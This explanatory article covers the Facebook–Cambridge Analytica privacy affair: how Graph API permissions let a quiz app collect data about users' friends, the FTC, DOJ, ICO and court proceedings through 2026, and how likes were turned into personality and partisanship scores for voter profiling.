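# Cambridge Analytica and Social-Graph Privacy: How Platforms Exposed Friends' Data, What Regulators Did, and What It Means for AI Assistants

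## Social graphs, app platforms and the 2018 disclosure

The Facebook–Cambridge Analytica affair was a privacy scandal over data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles. A university psychologist collected the data through a quiz app in 2014 and passed it to a political consultancy. Only about 270,000 people used the app, and almost everyone else in the data was a friend of one of them. Facebook allowed apps to collect friends' data at the time, and largely ended the practice in 2015. The Guardian and The New York Times brought the story to a worldwide audience in March 2018, and courts were still dealing with it in late 2026.

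The central problem in the affair was that one person could agree to share information about other people. AI assistants with access to someone's email or address book raise the same problem, because messages and contact lists include information about people who never agreed to that access.

### One user, three friends and a quiz

A social graph is a record of who is connected to whom, with the data attached to each person and connection. Suppose Ruth is friends with Omar, Jess and Tom on Facebook, and Omar is also friends with Jess. Facebook records these four friendships, along with each person's birthday, home city and liked pages. By 2018 its whole graph covered more than two billion people.

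Facebook is also a platform, meaning that outsiders, known as third-party developers, can build products on top of it. One of them might write a personality quiz and connect it to Facebook. The quiz gets its data through Facebook's Graph API. An application programming interface (API) is a set of requests that one program can use to get data from another or have it perform actions. Facebook explained at the launch that every object in the Graph API had its own web address, so the quiz could ask for the pages Ruth had liked much as a browser asks for a web page.

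The quiz also needs a permission (developers call it a scope), a named category of data or action that a user allows an app to use. When Ruth opens the quiz, a screen lists what the developer wants, and she clicks to allow it. The developer gets one profile if the list covers only her own birthday and likes, and up to four if it also covers her friends'. Omar, Jess and Tom see no screen, but the developer may still receive their data, depending on their privacy settings, and they have no particular reason to find out.

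The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, later called people like Ruth "app users" and people like Omar, Jess and Tom "affected friends", meaning people whose data an app received because a friend used it.

The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), alleged that the quiz app took data from 250,000 to 270,000 users and 50 to 65 million of their friends, or roughly 200 friends per user.

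Other reported totals don't all count the same thing. In April 2018, Facebook estimated up to 87 million people, while Cambridge Analytica said 30 million. The smaller figure resembles the FTC complaint's count of at least 30 million identifiable US consumers among the affected friends. It also resembles the first New York Times report's figure, as summarized by Fortune (2018), of about 30 million profiles with enough detail to be linked to other data sources.

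### Why Facebook opened its graph

Facebook opened to outside developers on a large scale in May 2007. *Facebook Platform Launches* (Blizzard, 2007) announced that they would have the same access to the social graph as Facebook's own photo and event features. The post also promised that apps could spread through profiles and news feeds as people saw what their friends were using, and could reach millions without an advertising budget. Developers could sell advertising on their own pages inside Facebook and keep the business they had built.

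Some of these products made little sense without friends' data. A birthday calendar needs other people's birthdays, and a game that finds opponents among a player's friends needs a list of those friends. There was therefore a legitimate reason to give apps data about people other than the person who installed them. But a developer who wanted the friends' data for its own sake could use the same access.

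Facebook launched the Graph API at its developer conference on 21 April 2010 and made two changes to the terms on which developers got data. Beard (2010), in *A New Data Model*, announced a single permission screen on which an app could request all the data it wanted at once, including friends' information. Facebook also dropped a rule that had stopped developers from keeping most data for more than 24 hours. Under that rule, apps with millions of users had to contact Facebook's servers millions of times a day just to show people their own names. The Next Web (2010) reported that developers cheered its removal. But developers who could keep the data could also copy it, and from then on Facebook relied mostly on its written policies to control where the copies went.

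Beard's principle for the new terms was that "user data belongs to the user", who should have transparency and control over it. That is clear enough for Ruth's own birthday but much less clear for Omar's, since Ruth is the person at the permission screen.

Facebook also benefited from the arrangement. Outside developers, at their own expense, gave people more reasons to use the site. The 2010 launch also put Facebook's Like button on other companies' websites. If a site had adopted the Open Graph protocol, a companion system for describing web pages to Facebook, clicking the button could add the page to the user's Facebook profile. The Next Web described the Open Graph as a way of bringing information into Facebook. Facebook earned most of its money from advertising, so a record of what people liked was obviously useful to it. About 75 sites had the new buttons and feeds on the first day,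 and Huang (2010), in *After f8*, counted more than 50,000 a week later.

### The people and companies

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, ran the platform and wrote its rules. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher and lecturer at the University of Cambridge, built the quiz app, "thisisyourdigitallife", and founded a company called Global Science Research (GSR) in May 2014 to do the commercial work. SCL Group was a British contractor for political, government and military clients, and its affiliate SCL Elections contracted with GSR. Cambridge Analytica, a US company formed in December 2013 as part of SCL Group, sold voter profiling and targeted marketing to American campaigns. Alexander Nix ran both SCL Elections and Cambridge Analytica and signed the GSR contract. Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, became the whistleblower in 2018. Kogan had also passed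 data to Wylie's own firm, Eunoia Technologies.

Much of the detail about what these people did comes from allegations in the FTC's complaint, which the commission later adopted as findings. On 6 December 2019 it ruled unanimously that Cambridge Analytica had deceived Facebook users, according to LexBlog's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019). The alleged facts were never tested in a contested hearing. The company had not answered the complaint, and National Law Review's *FTC Opinion Holds False Express Privacy Claims are Material* explains that the commission's rules therefore let it accept the facts as alleged.

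Facebook itself confirmed the core of the story, so it doesn't depend on that ruling. Grewal (2018), the company's deputy general counsel, wrote in *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook* that about 270,000 people had downloaded the app, that Kogan had received some information about their friends, and that he had passed data to SCL and Cambridge Analytica.

### Timeline

- 21 April 2010: Facebook launches the Graph API, whose first version (v1.0) lets apps collect data about their users' friends.
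- April 2014: Facebook announces a second version without that access. Existing apps, Kogan's among them, get another year.
- Summer 2014: People in the United States take surveys for a few dollars each and let the app collect their Facebook data. By the FTC's account, SCL Elections and Cambridge Analytica cover the costs.
- 11 December 2015: The Guardian reports that Ted Cruz's presidential campaign is using Cambridge Analytica and data from Facebook. Other outlets pick it up the same day, among them Fortune, with Leswing (2015), in *Ted Cruz's Secret Weapon*. Facebook then demands that Kogan and the companies delete the data.
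- 16–17 March 2018: Facebook suspends SCL, Cambridge Analytica, Kogan and Wylie. The Guardian and The New York Times publish Wylie's account the next day.
- 10 April 2018: Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testifies before the US Congress.
- May 2018: Cambridge Analytica files for bankruptcy.
- 24 July 2019: The FTC announces that Facebook will pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it violated a 2012 privacy order.
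- 26 August 2026: Most US states announce a child-safety settlement with Meta worth up to about $17 billion, subject to court approval. The Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026) notes that it includes a payment over data shared with third parties like Cambridge Analytica. Kint (2026), in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*, puts that part at $459.3 million.
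- 21 October 2026: A judge orders Meta to pay New Mexico, which had sued on its own, $25 billion. Meta says it will appeal, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026). The jury verdict behind the order went beyond Cambridge Analytica: Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* lists hate speech and misinformation among its subjects.

### Was it a data breach?

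Many accounts call the affair a data breach, a term Facebook objected to from the start. On the morning of 17 March 2018, it added a paragraph to Grewal's announcement in which it called the claim "completely false". Grewal wrote that nobody had infiltrated a system or stolen a password, and that everyone involved had given their consent.

Grewal was right on the technical point. In security, a breach usually means that someone obtained data the system should have kept from them, for instance with a stolen password or through a server flaw. Kogan's app requested data through the Graph API, and Facebook's servers returned it as designed. Kogan broke Facebook's developer policies afterwards, by passing the data to SCL and Wylie. Cambridge Analytica offered a similar defense, telling Fortune that it had contracted Kogan's company to obtain data only in line with Facebook's rules.

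The claim about consent is much weaker. Grewal's own announcement describes the friends as people "who had their privacy settings set to allow it". For the tens of millions of affected friends, consent meant only that a setting allowed the sharing. They hadn't agreed to the quiz, and most had presumably never heard of it.

Even the people who took the quiz may not have known what they were agreeing to. The FTC alleged that the app promised not to download their names or "any other identifiable information". It still collected their Facebook user IDs, which link directly to their profiles. The FTC said Kogan and Cambridge Analytica added the promise after half of the survey participants had refused to give the app access.

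The Guardian chose to call the affair a data breach, as IAPP's *Rounding up the fallout from Facebook Cambridge Analytica* recorded. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci accepted Facebook's claim that no breach had occurred, but wrote in a post collected by Nieman Lab that the "not technically a breach" defense was more damning of Facebook's business model than a breach would have been.

This seems the better criticism. Facebook deliberately offered friends' data to developers, and any of them could have asked for it. Engineers can end a break-in by fixing the vulnerability, but ending this access meant changing the product and removing data that thousands of harmless apps relied on.

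The choice of word also matters in practice, because laws on data breaches often require a company to tell people when someone has obtained their data, while a developer breaking a platform's terms doesn't usually trigger that duty. When Facebook learned in 2015 that Kogan had passed the data on, it removed the app and demanded written confirmation that everyone had deleted their copies. It didn't begin notifying the people concerned until April 2018, after the press reports. Zuckerberg called the episode a "breach of trust" that spring, and journalists covering the New Mexico case in 2026 still called it a data breach.

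The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, contextual integrity, avoids much of this quarrel. It holds that information is subject to the norms of the setting it came from, and that privacy is intact when the information flows according to those norms. To judge a flow, one asks whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. A patient tells a doctor about an illness on the understanding that it stays within medical care. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the flow violates that norm, even though the doctor obtained the information properly. Similarly, Omar let Ruth see his liked pages because she was a friend. When a quiz developer copies them and a political consultancy uses them to profile voters, the flow violates the norm whether or not anyone broke into anything, because the information is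 the same but the recipients and terms have changed.

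## How an app could collect data about its users' friends

The quiz developer got the list of pages Omar had liked through Ruth's account. Once Ruth approved the quiz, Facebook let it look up information about her friends much as she could herself, and she could see most of what they had posted. Graph API v1.0 worked this way until Facebook closed it to most developers in 2015.

Much of the detail here consists of allegations from two complaints against Facebook, one by the US government and one by users. Facebook settled the government's case, and no trial tested the allegations. The most persuasive parts of the complaints quote Facebook's own settings pages and internal documents.

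### One request, step by step

Symeonidis, Biczók and colleagues (2018), in *Collateral damage of Facebook third-party applications*, describe the exchange between an app and Facebook. So does the *Consolidated Complaint* (2018) that the lawyers Weaver, Loeser and colleagues filed for Facebook users. For Ruth's quiz it would go like this:

1. The developer decides which permissions to request. Under v1.0, permissions for friends' data had names like `friends_birthday` and `friends_likes`. Say the quiz requests these two.
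2. Ruth opens the quiz, and Facebook shows her the permission screen. She accepts.
3. Facebook gives the quiz an access token, which works like a temporary password for acting on Ruth's behalf.
4. The quiz sends Facebook a request for data along with the token. Facebook's server checks the request and returns the data, and the developer stores it.

Omar, Jess and Tom take no part in this. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), Facebook sent friends' data automatically, based only on the app user's permission.

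Ruth didn't have much choice either. Business Insider reported in March 2018 that people could only press "Allow" or "Don't Allow", so she couldn't share her own birthday and hold back Omar's. It's less clear how much she could learn from the screen. Business Insider, drawing on researchers at MIT, wrote that Facebook had filed the friends' data under "basic information". In its Data Use Policy of June 2012, Facebook defined "basic info" more narrowly, as the user's ID, friend list and public information, and an app had to ask specifically for anything more. The policy is an appendix to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 20* (2019).

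The request itself is short. In simplified form, the quiz asks for:

`me/friends?fields=name,birthday,likes`

"Me" means Ruth because the token is hers. The line requests the name, birthday and liked pages of everyone on her friend list. Facebook returns a private item about a friend if Ruth has granted the matching permission and can see the item herself, and if the friend hasn't switched off sharing with other people's apps.

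Suppose all three friends show their birthdays and likes to friends only. Omar has never touched his app settings. Jess has unticked the boxes for birthdays and likes in hers. Tom has turned off Facebook's app platform altogether.

| Friend | App settings | What the quiz receives |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | Defaults | Name, user ID, birthday, liked pages |
| Jess | Birthday and likes unticked | Name, user ID |
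| Tom | Platform turned off | Nothing |

The quiz still gets Jess's name and user ID because Facebook treated them as public, and the boxes didn't cover public information or the friend list. If she had made her likes public, the quiz could have collected those too. The quiz can't get Tom's data, but he can't use any Facebook apps himself.

Ruth wouldn't necessarily see the data Facebook returned. In one version of the exchange, it went straight from Facebook's server to the developer's. In the other, it passed through her browser, where the app's code sent it on to the developer.

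If Omar changed his settings a week later, Facebook would stop sending his data, but the developer would still have the first copy. Facebook told people who had removed an app to contact the developer if they wanted it to delete their data, but Omar would need to know the quiz existed to do that.

### Thirty kinds of data

The Justice Department listed thirty kinds of data that developers could collect about affected friends:

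- **Background:** birthday, bio, hometown, current city, education history, work history, website address
- **Relationships and beliefs:** relationships, relationship details, religious and political views
- **Interests and memberships:** likes, interests, activities, groups, events, subscriptions
- **Posts:** status updates, notes, photos, videos, questions
- **Whereabouts:** check-ins, online presence
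- **Activity recorded by other apps and sites:** news articles, books, music, video watching, fitness, games, and other Open Graph activity

Some of these permissions revealed more than their names suggest. One Facebook employee pointed out that "relationship details" indicated a user's gender preferences, and wrote that people could perceive such permissions as "really sensitive".

Ordinary apps used friends' data for everyday features. A horoscope app might collect friends' birthdays, and TripAdvisor might collect their locations, hometowns and likes so that people could compare where they had been. In a dataset of popular apps from 2012 to 2014, Symeonidis and colleagues found that more than 10% of permission requests were for friends' data. Each of these requests covered every friend of every user who accepted it, so this minority of requests could account for most of the people affected.

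An app could also collect what friends wrote as part of the app user's own data. The *Consolidated Complaint* describes a permission called `read_mailbox`, which let developers read private messages between the app user and friends. The users' lawyers alleged that Facebook removed it only in July 2015, a few months after v1.0 had closed. Another permission, `read_stream`, let developers read the app user's news feed, including everything friends had posted there.

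The lawyers also alleged that, from at least 2012 to 2014, Facebook removed the record of each photo's intended audience before passing the photo to apps. The judge later wrote that he couldn't understand the significance of this. The significance seems to be that a developer who wanted to respect a friends-only setting had no way of knowing that a photo had one.

### Why "Friends only" didn't keep apps out

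Facebook users who wanted to share information only with friends would naturally go to the Privacy Settings page, where they could choose "Friends" as the audience for their posts. Similar menus appeared beside individual posts and profile details. These menus controlled which people could see the information on Facebook, but they didn't restrict the apps those people used unless the user chose "Only me", which also hid the item from friends.

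The controls that did affect friends' apps were on a different page, which Facebook called "Applications", "Apps" or "Applications and Websites" at various times. A panel headed "Apps others use" was at the bottom of that page, away from the settings for the user's own apps. Facebook explained there that people who could see a user's information "can bring it with them when they use apps". According to the Justice Department, no other text on any settings page told users that friends' apps could collect their data. Even the panel's wording is a little misleading, because it suggests that friends transferred the data themselves, when Facebook sent it and the friend may have thought only about taking a quiz.

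By default, Facebook shared every category in the panel except "Religious and political views" and "Interested in". The users' lawyers counted twenty clicks to untick the rest. Turning off the whole platform took five, but beside that option Facebook warned users that they would no longer be able to use apps and that their friends couldn't "interact and share with you using apps and websites". Facebook didn't mention the data it would otherwise keep sending out.

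People who used no apps had the least reason to look at these settings. The FTC had made this point in its earlier complaint against Facebook, which it settled in 2012. Facebook had described the Applications page, beside the link to it, as a way to control the information available to "applications you use". A person who used none could reasonably skip the page and conclude that their privacy settings were complete, even though their data was still available to friends' apps by default.

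The Justice Department alleged, without giving an exact figure, that only a very low percentage of users opted out of the defaults in either way. According to the FTC, about 586,000 of Facebook's hundreds of millions of users had blocked friends' apps from all their profile information as of November 2009. The next month, the FTC said, Facebook made names, profile pictures, genders, friend lists, liked pages and networks public, and overrode those people's choices for all of these items.

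Around the time of its 2012 settlement with the FTC, Facebook added a warning at the top of its Privacy Settings page. It reminded users that the people they shared with "can always share your information with others, including apps". Facebook removed the warning from its desktop site about four months after the settlement's consent order took effect in August 2012. It removed the mobile version around March 2013, together with the mobile page's link to the app settings.

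In December 2012 Facebook had also introduced Privacy Shortcuts, which it promoted as a way to find "key settings". Users could limit their posts to friends there too, and again Facebook didn't mention the apps their friends used.

The line was a weak warning because it didn't mention that the sharing happened by default or where to turn it off. But people saw it when they were trying to limit their audience, and Facebook removed it while still sending the data. Removing it is harder to defend than the original omission, since Facebook had just settled a complaint about the same settings.

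### Developers only had to tick a box

Almost anyone could become a developer, and developers could easily request data about users' friends. They ticked a box to agree to Facebook's policies, and the Justice Department alleged that Facebook generally did no other screening before giving them access.

Facebook's policies for developers were fairly strict. Under the June 2012 terms, developers could request only the data they needed to run their app. They couldn't sell it or pass it to an advertising network or data broker, and they had to delete a user's data on request. Facebook also reserved the right to audit apps.

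But Facebook did little to check compliance in advance. It used an automated tool to confirm that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but didn't review what the policy said. It also routinely granted broad permissions without asking whether the app needed them. According to the FTC's earlier complaint, before July 2010 a quiz about a television show could often get a user's relationship status and the web address of every photo and video they had uploaded.

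Facebook relied instead on punishing developers after they broke the rules, when they already had the data. Doing that well required good records of which developers had taken what data, but the Justice Department alleged that Facebook had no organized system for tracking this. When Facebook began an investigation in March 2018, it couldn't establish where most of the data had gone or how developers had used it.

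Years earlier, in September 2013, Facebook had audited a set of apps and found that they had made hundreds of millions of requests over 30 days, including for friends' photos, likes and work histories. One app had made more than 450 million requests, about 33 times its number of monthly users. A high ratio doesn't prove misuse, because an app with a real social feature may need to look up many friends for each user, sometimes repeatedly. But an employee who saw the results was surprised that "we are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason".

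A month later, senior managers noted that developers were widely misusing the permissions for friends' data, and that apps were making more than 800 billion API calls of all kinds each month. According to reports that managers considered in 2014, more than 13,000 apps were requesting friends' data every day.

By then Facebook had already decided to end the access. The reason, according to an internal document from around August 2013, was that users "should not be able to act as a proxy" for getting personal information about friends who had shown no interest in an app. Critics made essentially the same objection in 2018. Existing apps nevertheless kept the access until April 2015.

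Money affected some of the decisions in between. According to the Justice Department, Facebook considered sorting apps in 2013 by how much they spent on its mobile advertising. It would have asked those that spent more than $250,000 to confirm that they needed the data, and cut off access for those that spent less. A developer's advertising spending doesn't show whether its app needs data about users' friends.

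### The defense that users had agreed

Facebook's main defense is that it had told users their friends' apps could collect their data. It disclosed this in its terms from about 2009. In the June 2012 Data Use Policy, it warned that anyone who could see a post could share it with others, including the apps and games they used. It also said which page had the controls, and explained that users who wanted to block friends' apps completely had to stop using apps themselves.

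The policy also gave the example of a music app that shows users what their friends are listening to. The app needs a user's friend list to work out which of those friends also use it.

The example is fair, but it doesn't justify giving apps nearly everything. A music app needs a friend list and perhaps the friends' musical tastes, but has no obvious use for their check-ins or work histories. Facebook could have approved permissions based on what each app did, as its own rule about necessary data implied it should.

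In September 2019, Facebook asked Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to dismiss the users' lawsuit, and he considered whether they had legally agreed to the sharing of their data. At that stage he had to assume that the users' factual allegations were true, so he made no findings about what Facebook had done.

Chhabria accepted much of the defense. He found that the terms disclosed the practice and told users to adjust their application settings as well as their privacy settings. California law required him to pretend that users had read the terms before clicking to accept them, "even though we all know virtually none of them did". Users who joined after the disclosure appeared and didn't properly adjust their app settings had therefore legally consented, though he added that virtually nobody had consented in the everyday sense.

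Chhabria also criticized the government's complaint for leaving out the wording of the Data Use Policy. The criticism is reasonable, since the complaint described the settings pages but not the terms. But he didn't think the omission necessarily undermined the government's case. Although California law let Facebook bury the disclosure in fine print, the FTC's 2012 order required it to disclose such practices prominently.

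The consent Chhabria recognized had two limits. The first concerned users who joined before about 2009, when the disclosure seems to have first appeared. Facebook argued that they had agreed in advance to later changes in its terms. Chhabria replied that such an agreement covers only changes made in good faith, and that adding the disclosure without notifying users directly might not qualify. Those users could continue to sue over the sharing itself.

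The second limit applied to everyone. Facebook had written that an app would "be allowed" to use a friend's information "only in connection with the person that gave the permission". In Chhabria's view, this clearly ruled out selling the information or using it to build a profile for targeted advertising. Facebook read the sentence as a description of its rules for developers that did not guarantee they would obey. Chhabria thought a reasonable user could also take it to mean that Facebook was actively policing developers, or that its systems physically prevented other uses. On either of those last two readings, Facebook had misled its users, so he let the claims over misuse go ahead.

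Facebook had also argued more broadly that people lose any privacy interest in information once they show it to friends on social media. Chhabria said this "could not be more wrong". He wrote that someone who emails a few colleagues about a medical diagnosis hasn't given the email provider permission to pass it on to anyone interested. He also pointed out that Facebook had assured the California Supreme Court in a different case that its audience settings "cannot be overridden by others".

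Courts in Washington, D.C., have considered the same defense under a local consumer-protection law. Meta argued that its 2014 privacy policy had specifically told users that friends could re-share whatever they posted. In 2023 the trial judge, Maurice Ross, agreed that no reasonable user could have been misled, according to MediaPost's *Court Restores D.C. Charges Against Meta*. An appeals court reversed the decision in July 2025 because Ross had required "clear and convincing" evidence. Bloomberg Law's *DC Gets Facebook User Data Deception Lawsuit Revived on Appeal* (2025) reports that the district only had to show that an unintentional misrepresentation was more likely than not, the lower standard used in most civil cases.

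## How the data became voter profiles, and whether the profiles worked

Cambridge Analytica wanted friends' data so that it could estimate American voters' personalities and help campaigns choose ads to suit them. When the story broke in 2018, many people concluded that the company had used Facebook to swing the 2016 US presidential election. That conclusion depends on three claims: that the company got the data, that it could estimate people's traits from it, and that ads chosen with those estimates changed votes. The company almost certainly got the data. Estimating traits from Facebook likes also works, though less well than the headlines suggested. Nobody has shown that the ads changed votes.

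### The contract and the app

According to the FTC, Nix and his colleagues learned in late 2013 or early 2014 about research at the University of Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre on predicting personality from Facebook likes. They approached academics there, and also Kogan, who had relevant expertise and an app he had already registered with Facebook for his own lab. The app became valuable in April 2014, because only existing apps got the extra year of access to friends' data.

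Facebook had a chance to look closely at the app on 6 May 2014, when Kogan applied to keep extended permissions for research after the year ran out. Facebook refused because the request would have broken its terms of service, but it left the app running. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, reported this in its final letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020), after going through 31 servers, 42 computers and more than 300,000 documents.

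SCL Elections, acting for Cambridge Analytica, signed its contract with Kogan's company GSR on 4 June 2014. GSR agreed to collect Facebook data about people in 11 US states, score each person's personality, match the people to voter records that SCL supplied, and return the matched records. Kogan then converted his lab's app into thisisyourdigitallife.

Cambridge Analytica and SCL revised the app's terms of use, paid more than $500,000 in costs, helped with the matching, and added survey questions about national security because the subject interested one of their American clients.

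Qualtrics, a survey company in Utah, recruited the paid participants in four waves over the summer. The permission request they saw contained the false promise about names and identifiable information. The FTC described that promise as a response to early refusals.

The app collected the following from app users and their friends:

| Data | App users | Affected friends |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook user ID | Yes | Yes |
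| Name | No | Yes |
| Gender, birthdate, current city | Yes | Yes |
| Likes of public pages | Yes | Yes |
| Friend list | Yes | No |

The part of the promise about names may have been literally true for the people who read it, but their user IDs still identified them. The app did collect their friends' names, and those friends never saw the promise.

In *Opinion of the Commission*, Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips inferred from the early refusals that the promise was meant to change people's minds, and that it probably did so for a substantial number. The FTC charged the company only with deception, so the case didn't depend on whether taking the friends' data was unfair in itself.

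GSR had described the collection more accurately elsewhere. The Intercept's *Facebook Failed to Protect 30 Million Users From Having Their Data Harvested* describes a GSR survey that paid workers $1 or $2 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. GSR told them the app would download basic demographics and likes "from you and your friends". Some workers warned each other about it on message boards.

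### Scores for people who answered nothing

Kogan had survey answers and likes for each app user, and he used them to train a model that could predict the answers from the likes alone. He could then run the model on anyone whose likes he had, including people who had never taken the survey. If Ruth's quiz had been Kogan's, her answers would have helped train the model, which would then have scored Omar's personality from the pages he liked.

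The scores covered openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, five traits that psychologists abbreviate as OCEAN. Because each survey wave asked different questions, Kogan also produced scores for political enthusiasm, political orientation, how often a person voted, how consistently they voted for one party, and their views on particular controversies. He generally wanted a person to have liked at least ten public pages before he was confident in a score.

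A campaign can't do much with a personality score unless it knows which voter the score belongs to. The team therefore ran a small trial before the main surveys to see whether Facebook profiles could be matched to voter records, and found that they could. According to the ICO, GSR and SCL matched people by name, date of birth and location, which explains the app's short list of fields. A finished record could combine a voter's ID, name, address and age with commercial data, a predicted personality, and a score predicting whether the person was a Republican or a Democrat.

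SCL then used machine learning to calculate more scores, including partisanship. Some of this work drew on likes for pages such as "the Bible", "gay rights" and "National Rifle Association". The scores let SCL group similar people as possible audiences for political ads.

The first deliveries covered about 2.1 million voters in autumn 2014. In January 2015, the two companies agreed to extend the project to the remaining 39 states, with a smaller set of personality scores. In April they agreed to add the Facebook data that Kogan had used to train his model, and data on whether people in the second set had liked any of about 500 pages that SCL and Cambridge Analytica had picked. GSR made its last transfer in May 2015. The companies had discussed further projects but couldn't agree on terms, and SCL considered repeating the survey itself to train its own models.

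### Counting the people

The table shows whom each of the published totals covers.

| Number | Whom it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000–270,000 | App users in the United States | FTC |
| About 300,000 | App users worldwide | ICO |
| 50–65 million | Affected friends | FTC |
| At least 30 million | Identifiable US consumers among those friends | FTC |
| About 30 million | US registered voters whose data GSR shared with SCL and Wylie's firm, Eunoia | ICO |
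| Up to 87 million | Everyone whose data the app collected, worldwide | Facebook's estimate, given by the ICO |

The best-known figure, 87 million, is an upper estimate that includes people whose data never reached Cambridge Analytica in a usable form. The 30 million figure is more relevant to American elections. It is smaller partly because GSR had to match each person to a voter record, and friends who lived abroad or weren't registered to vote presumably had none. The project cost more than $500,000, or roughly two cents per matched voter.

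Facebook also estimated that the app had collected data about at least a million people in the United Kingdom. It gave the number of British app users as 1,040 in one statement and 1,765 in another. Both numbers are too small to account for a million friends, so most of the British people affected were probably friends of app users in other countries.

In 2017, a year before the scandal, The Intercept cited a source who said that 185,000 survey participants had yielded 30 million usable profiles. Kogan had told an audience in Singapore in late 2014 that he had a sample of more than 50 million people. A Facebook spokesperson told The Intercept that the company's investigation had so far found nothing to suggest wrongdoing.

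### Certificates of deletion

Kogan and SCL both certified that they had deleted the data, as Facebook had demanded in December 2015. Nix signed SCL's certificate only on or around 3 April 2017. He declared that all the Facebook data from the app had been "accounted for and permanently deleted and destroyed".

The ICO used emails and interviews to reconstruct what had happened inside the company. Staff searched the servers by keyword in early 2016 and deleted what they found. In April 2017, around the time Nix signed, they ran scripts to delete more data from linked databases and backups, including a database called "kogan_import". The company therefore still had some of Kogan's data during the November 2016 presidential election, although that doesn't show that anyone used it.

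Investigators also found other copies of data that seemed to have come from GSR and SCL in several places, including personal Gmail accounts. They found evidence that people had shared it with staff at Eunoia and at the universities of Cambridge and Toronto. The FTC alleged in July 2019 that individuals or other entities still had the data, or models derived from it.

The models are harder to deal with than the data. Once SCL had used Omar's likes to calculate a score and added it to his voter record, deleting the likes would not remove the score. Deleting the record too would still leave the model trained on his friends' answers, which SCL could use to score new people. In 2015 Facebook demanded the deletion of Facebook data, but it had no independent way to check whether even that data had been deleted. The FTC's later orders against Kogan and Nix also covered algorithms derived from the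 data.

### What likes reveal about a person

The research that attracted Nix was real and had appeared in a leading journal. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used data from 58,466 American volunteers. These people had taken psychological tests through an earlier Facebook app, myPersonality, and shared their likes. The method had three steps:

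1. The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 things people had liked. A cell contained 1 if the person had liked the item and 0 otherwise.
2. They reduced the columns to 100 summary numbers per person, written C₁ to C₁₀₀, with a technique called singular-value decomposition. It finds groups of items that the same people tend to like.
3. They fitted an equation that predicts a trait from the summary numbers. For age or a personality trait it has the form: predicted trait = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀. The α and β values are the constants that best fit people whose traits the researchers already knew.

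They tested each equation on volunteers whom they had left out when fitting it.

For yes-or-no attributes, accuracy was measured by how often the model could correctly tell apart two random people, one from each group. Guessing would score 50%. The model scored 95% for African Americans and white Americans, 85% for Democrats and Republicans, and 88% for gay and heterosexual men. The 85% doesn't mean that the model correctly labels 85% of all voters.

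Many of the likes that helped predict a trait had no obvious connection to it. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay pages, so the model relied on popular pages that were each only slightly informative. Omar therefore couldn't keep his sexuality or politics private just by avoiding pages that mention them.

The model was much less accurate for personality. Kosinski and colleagues measured accuracy here with a correlation, which is 0 when predictions are useless and 1 when they match perfectly. The correlation was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and 0.30 or less for the other three traits.

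A correlation of 0.40 is respectable in psychology but fairly weak for judging an individual. Suppose a company uses such scores to pick out the more extraverted half of a population, and that both the scores and the real trait follow bell curves. With a correlation of r, it would classify ½ + arcsin(r)/π of people correctly. That is about 63% when r is 0.40, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Questionnaires are also imperfect. When people took the openness test twice, their two scores correlated at only about 0.50, so the likes were nearly as informative about that trait as a second test.

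Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell then compared the computer's judgments with those of people's friends in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015). In a sample of 86,220 volunteers, predictions from likes had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own questionnaire scores, compared with 0.49 for judgments by their Facebook friends. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, which announced the study, the computer needed ten likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse.

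The study is weak evidence that Facebook knew people better than their husbands and wives did. It compared every judgment with how the volunteers had described themselves, and the friends and relatives had only filled in a ten-item form. The gap was also small. By the same calculation as above, a correlation of 0.56 would sort about 69% of people into the correct half, and 0.49 would sort about 66%.

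Later research is closer to the 2013 figures. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, who found that predictions from social media had correlations between 0.29 for agreeableness and 0.40 for extraversion. Another meta-analysis, by Marengo and Montag, put the average correlation at about 0.3.

### Cambridge Analytica's own models

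The company's scores were probably less accurate than the published ones. Kogan required only ten likes per person, while the median volunteer in the 2013 study had 68. Even if his model was as good as the one in the 2015 study, it would be about as accurate as a colleague's opinion for someone with ten likes.

The ICO tried to reconstruct SCL's methods from the material it had seized. SCL mostly used free, widely available software libraries, tested several standard kinds of model, and kept whichever gave the best predictions. The models had some success with people whose data SCL had used to train them. The ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else, although it gave no figures. Some SCL staff also doubted the results and worried that the company's public claims went beyond what it was doing.

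Those claims included having more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought may have been exaggerated. An inventory from September 2015 lists about 500 points of commercial consumer data for 160 million people, and 3,000 for 100 million. It also lists 570 points of Facebook likes and ten of psychographic data for 30 million.

The Facebook data was only part of a large database, and the company could buy most of the rest legally. For many campaign decisions, a record of how often someone votes is probably more useful than a rough estimate of their openness. But Nix promoted the personality scores as what set the company apart. He said neurotic voters responded to "rational and fear-based" arguments, and that introverted, agreeable ones cared more about tradition, family and community.

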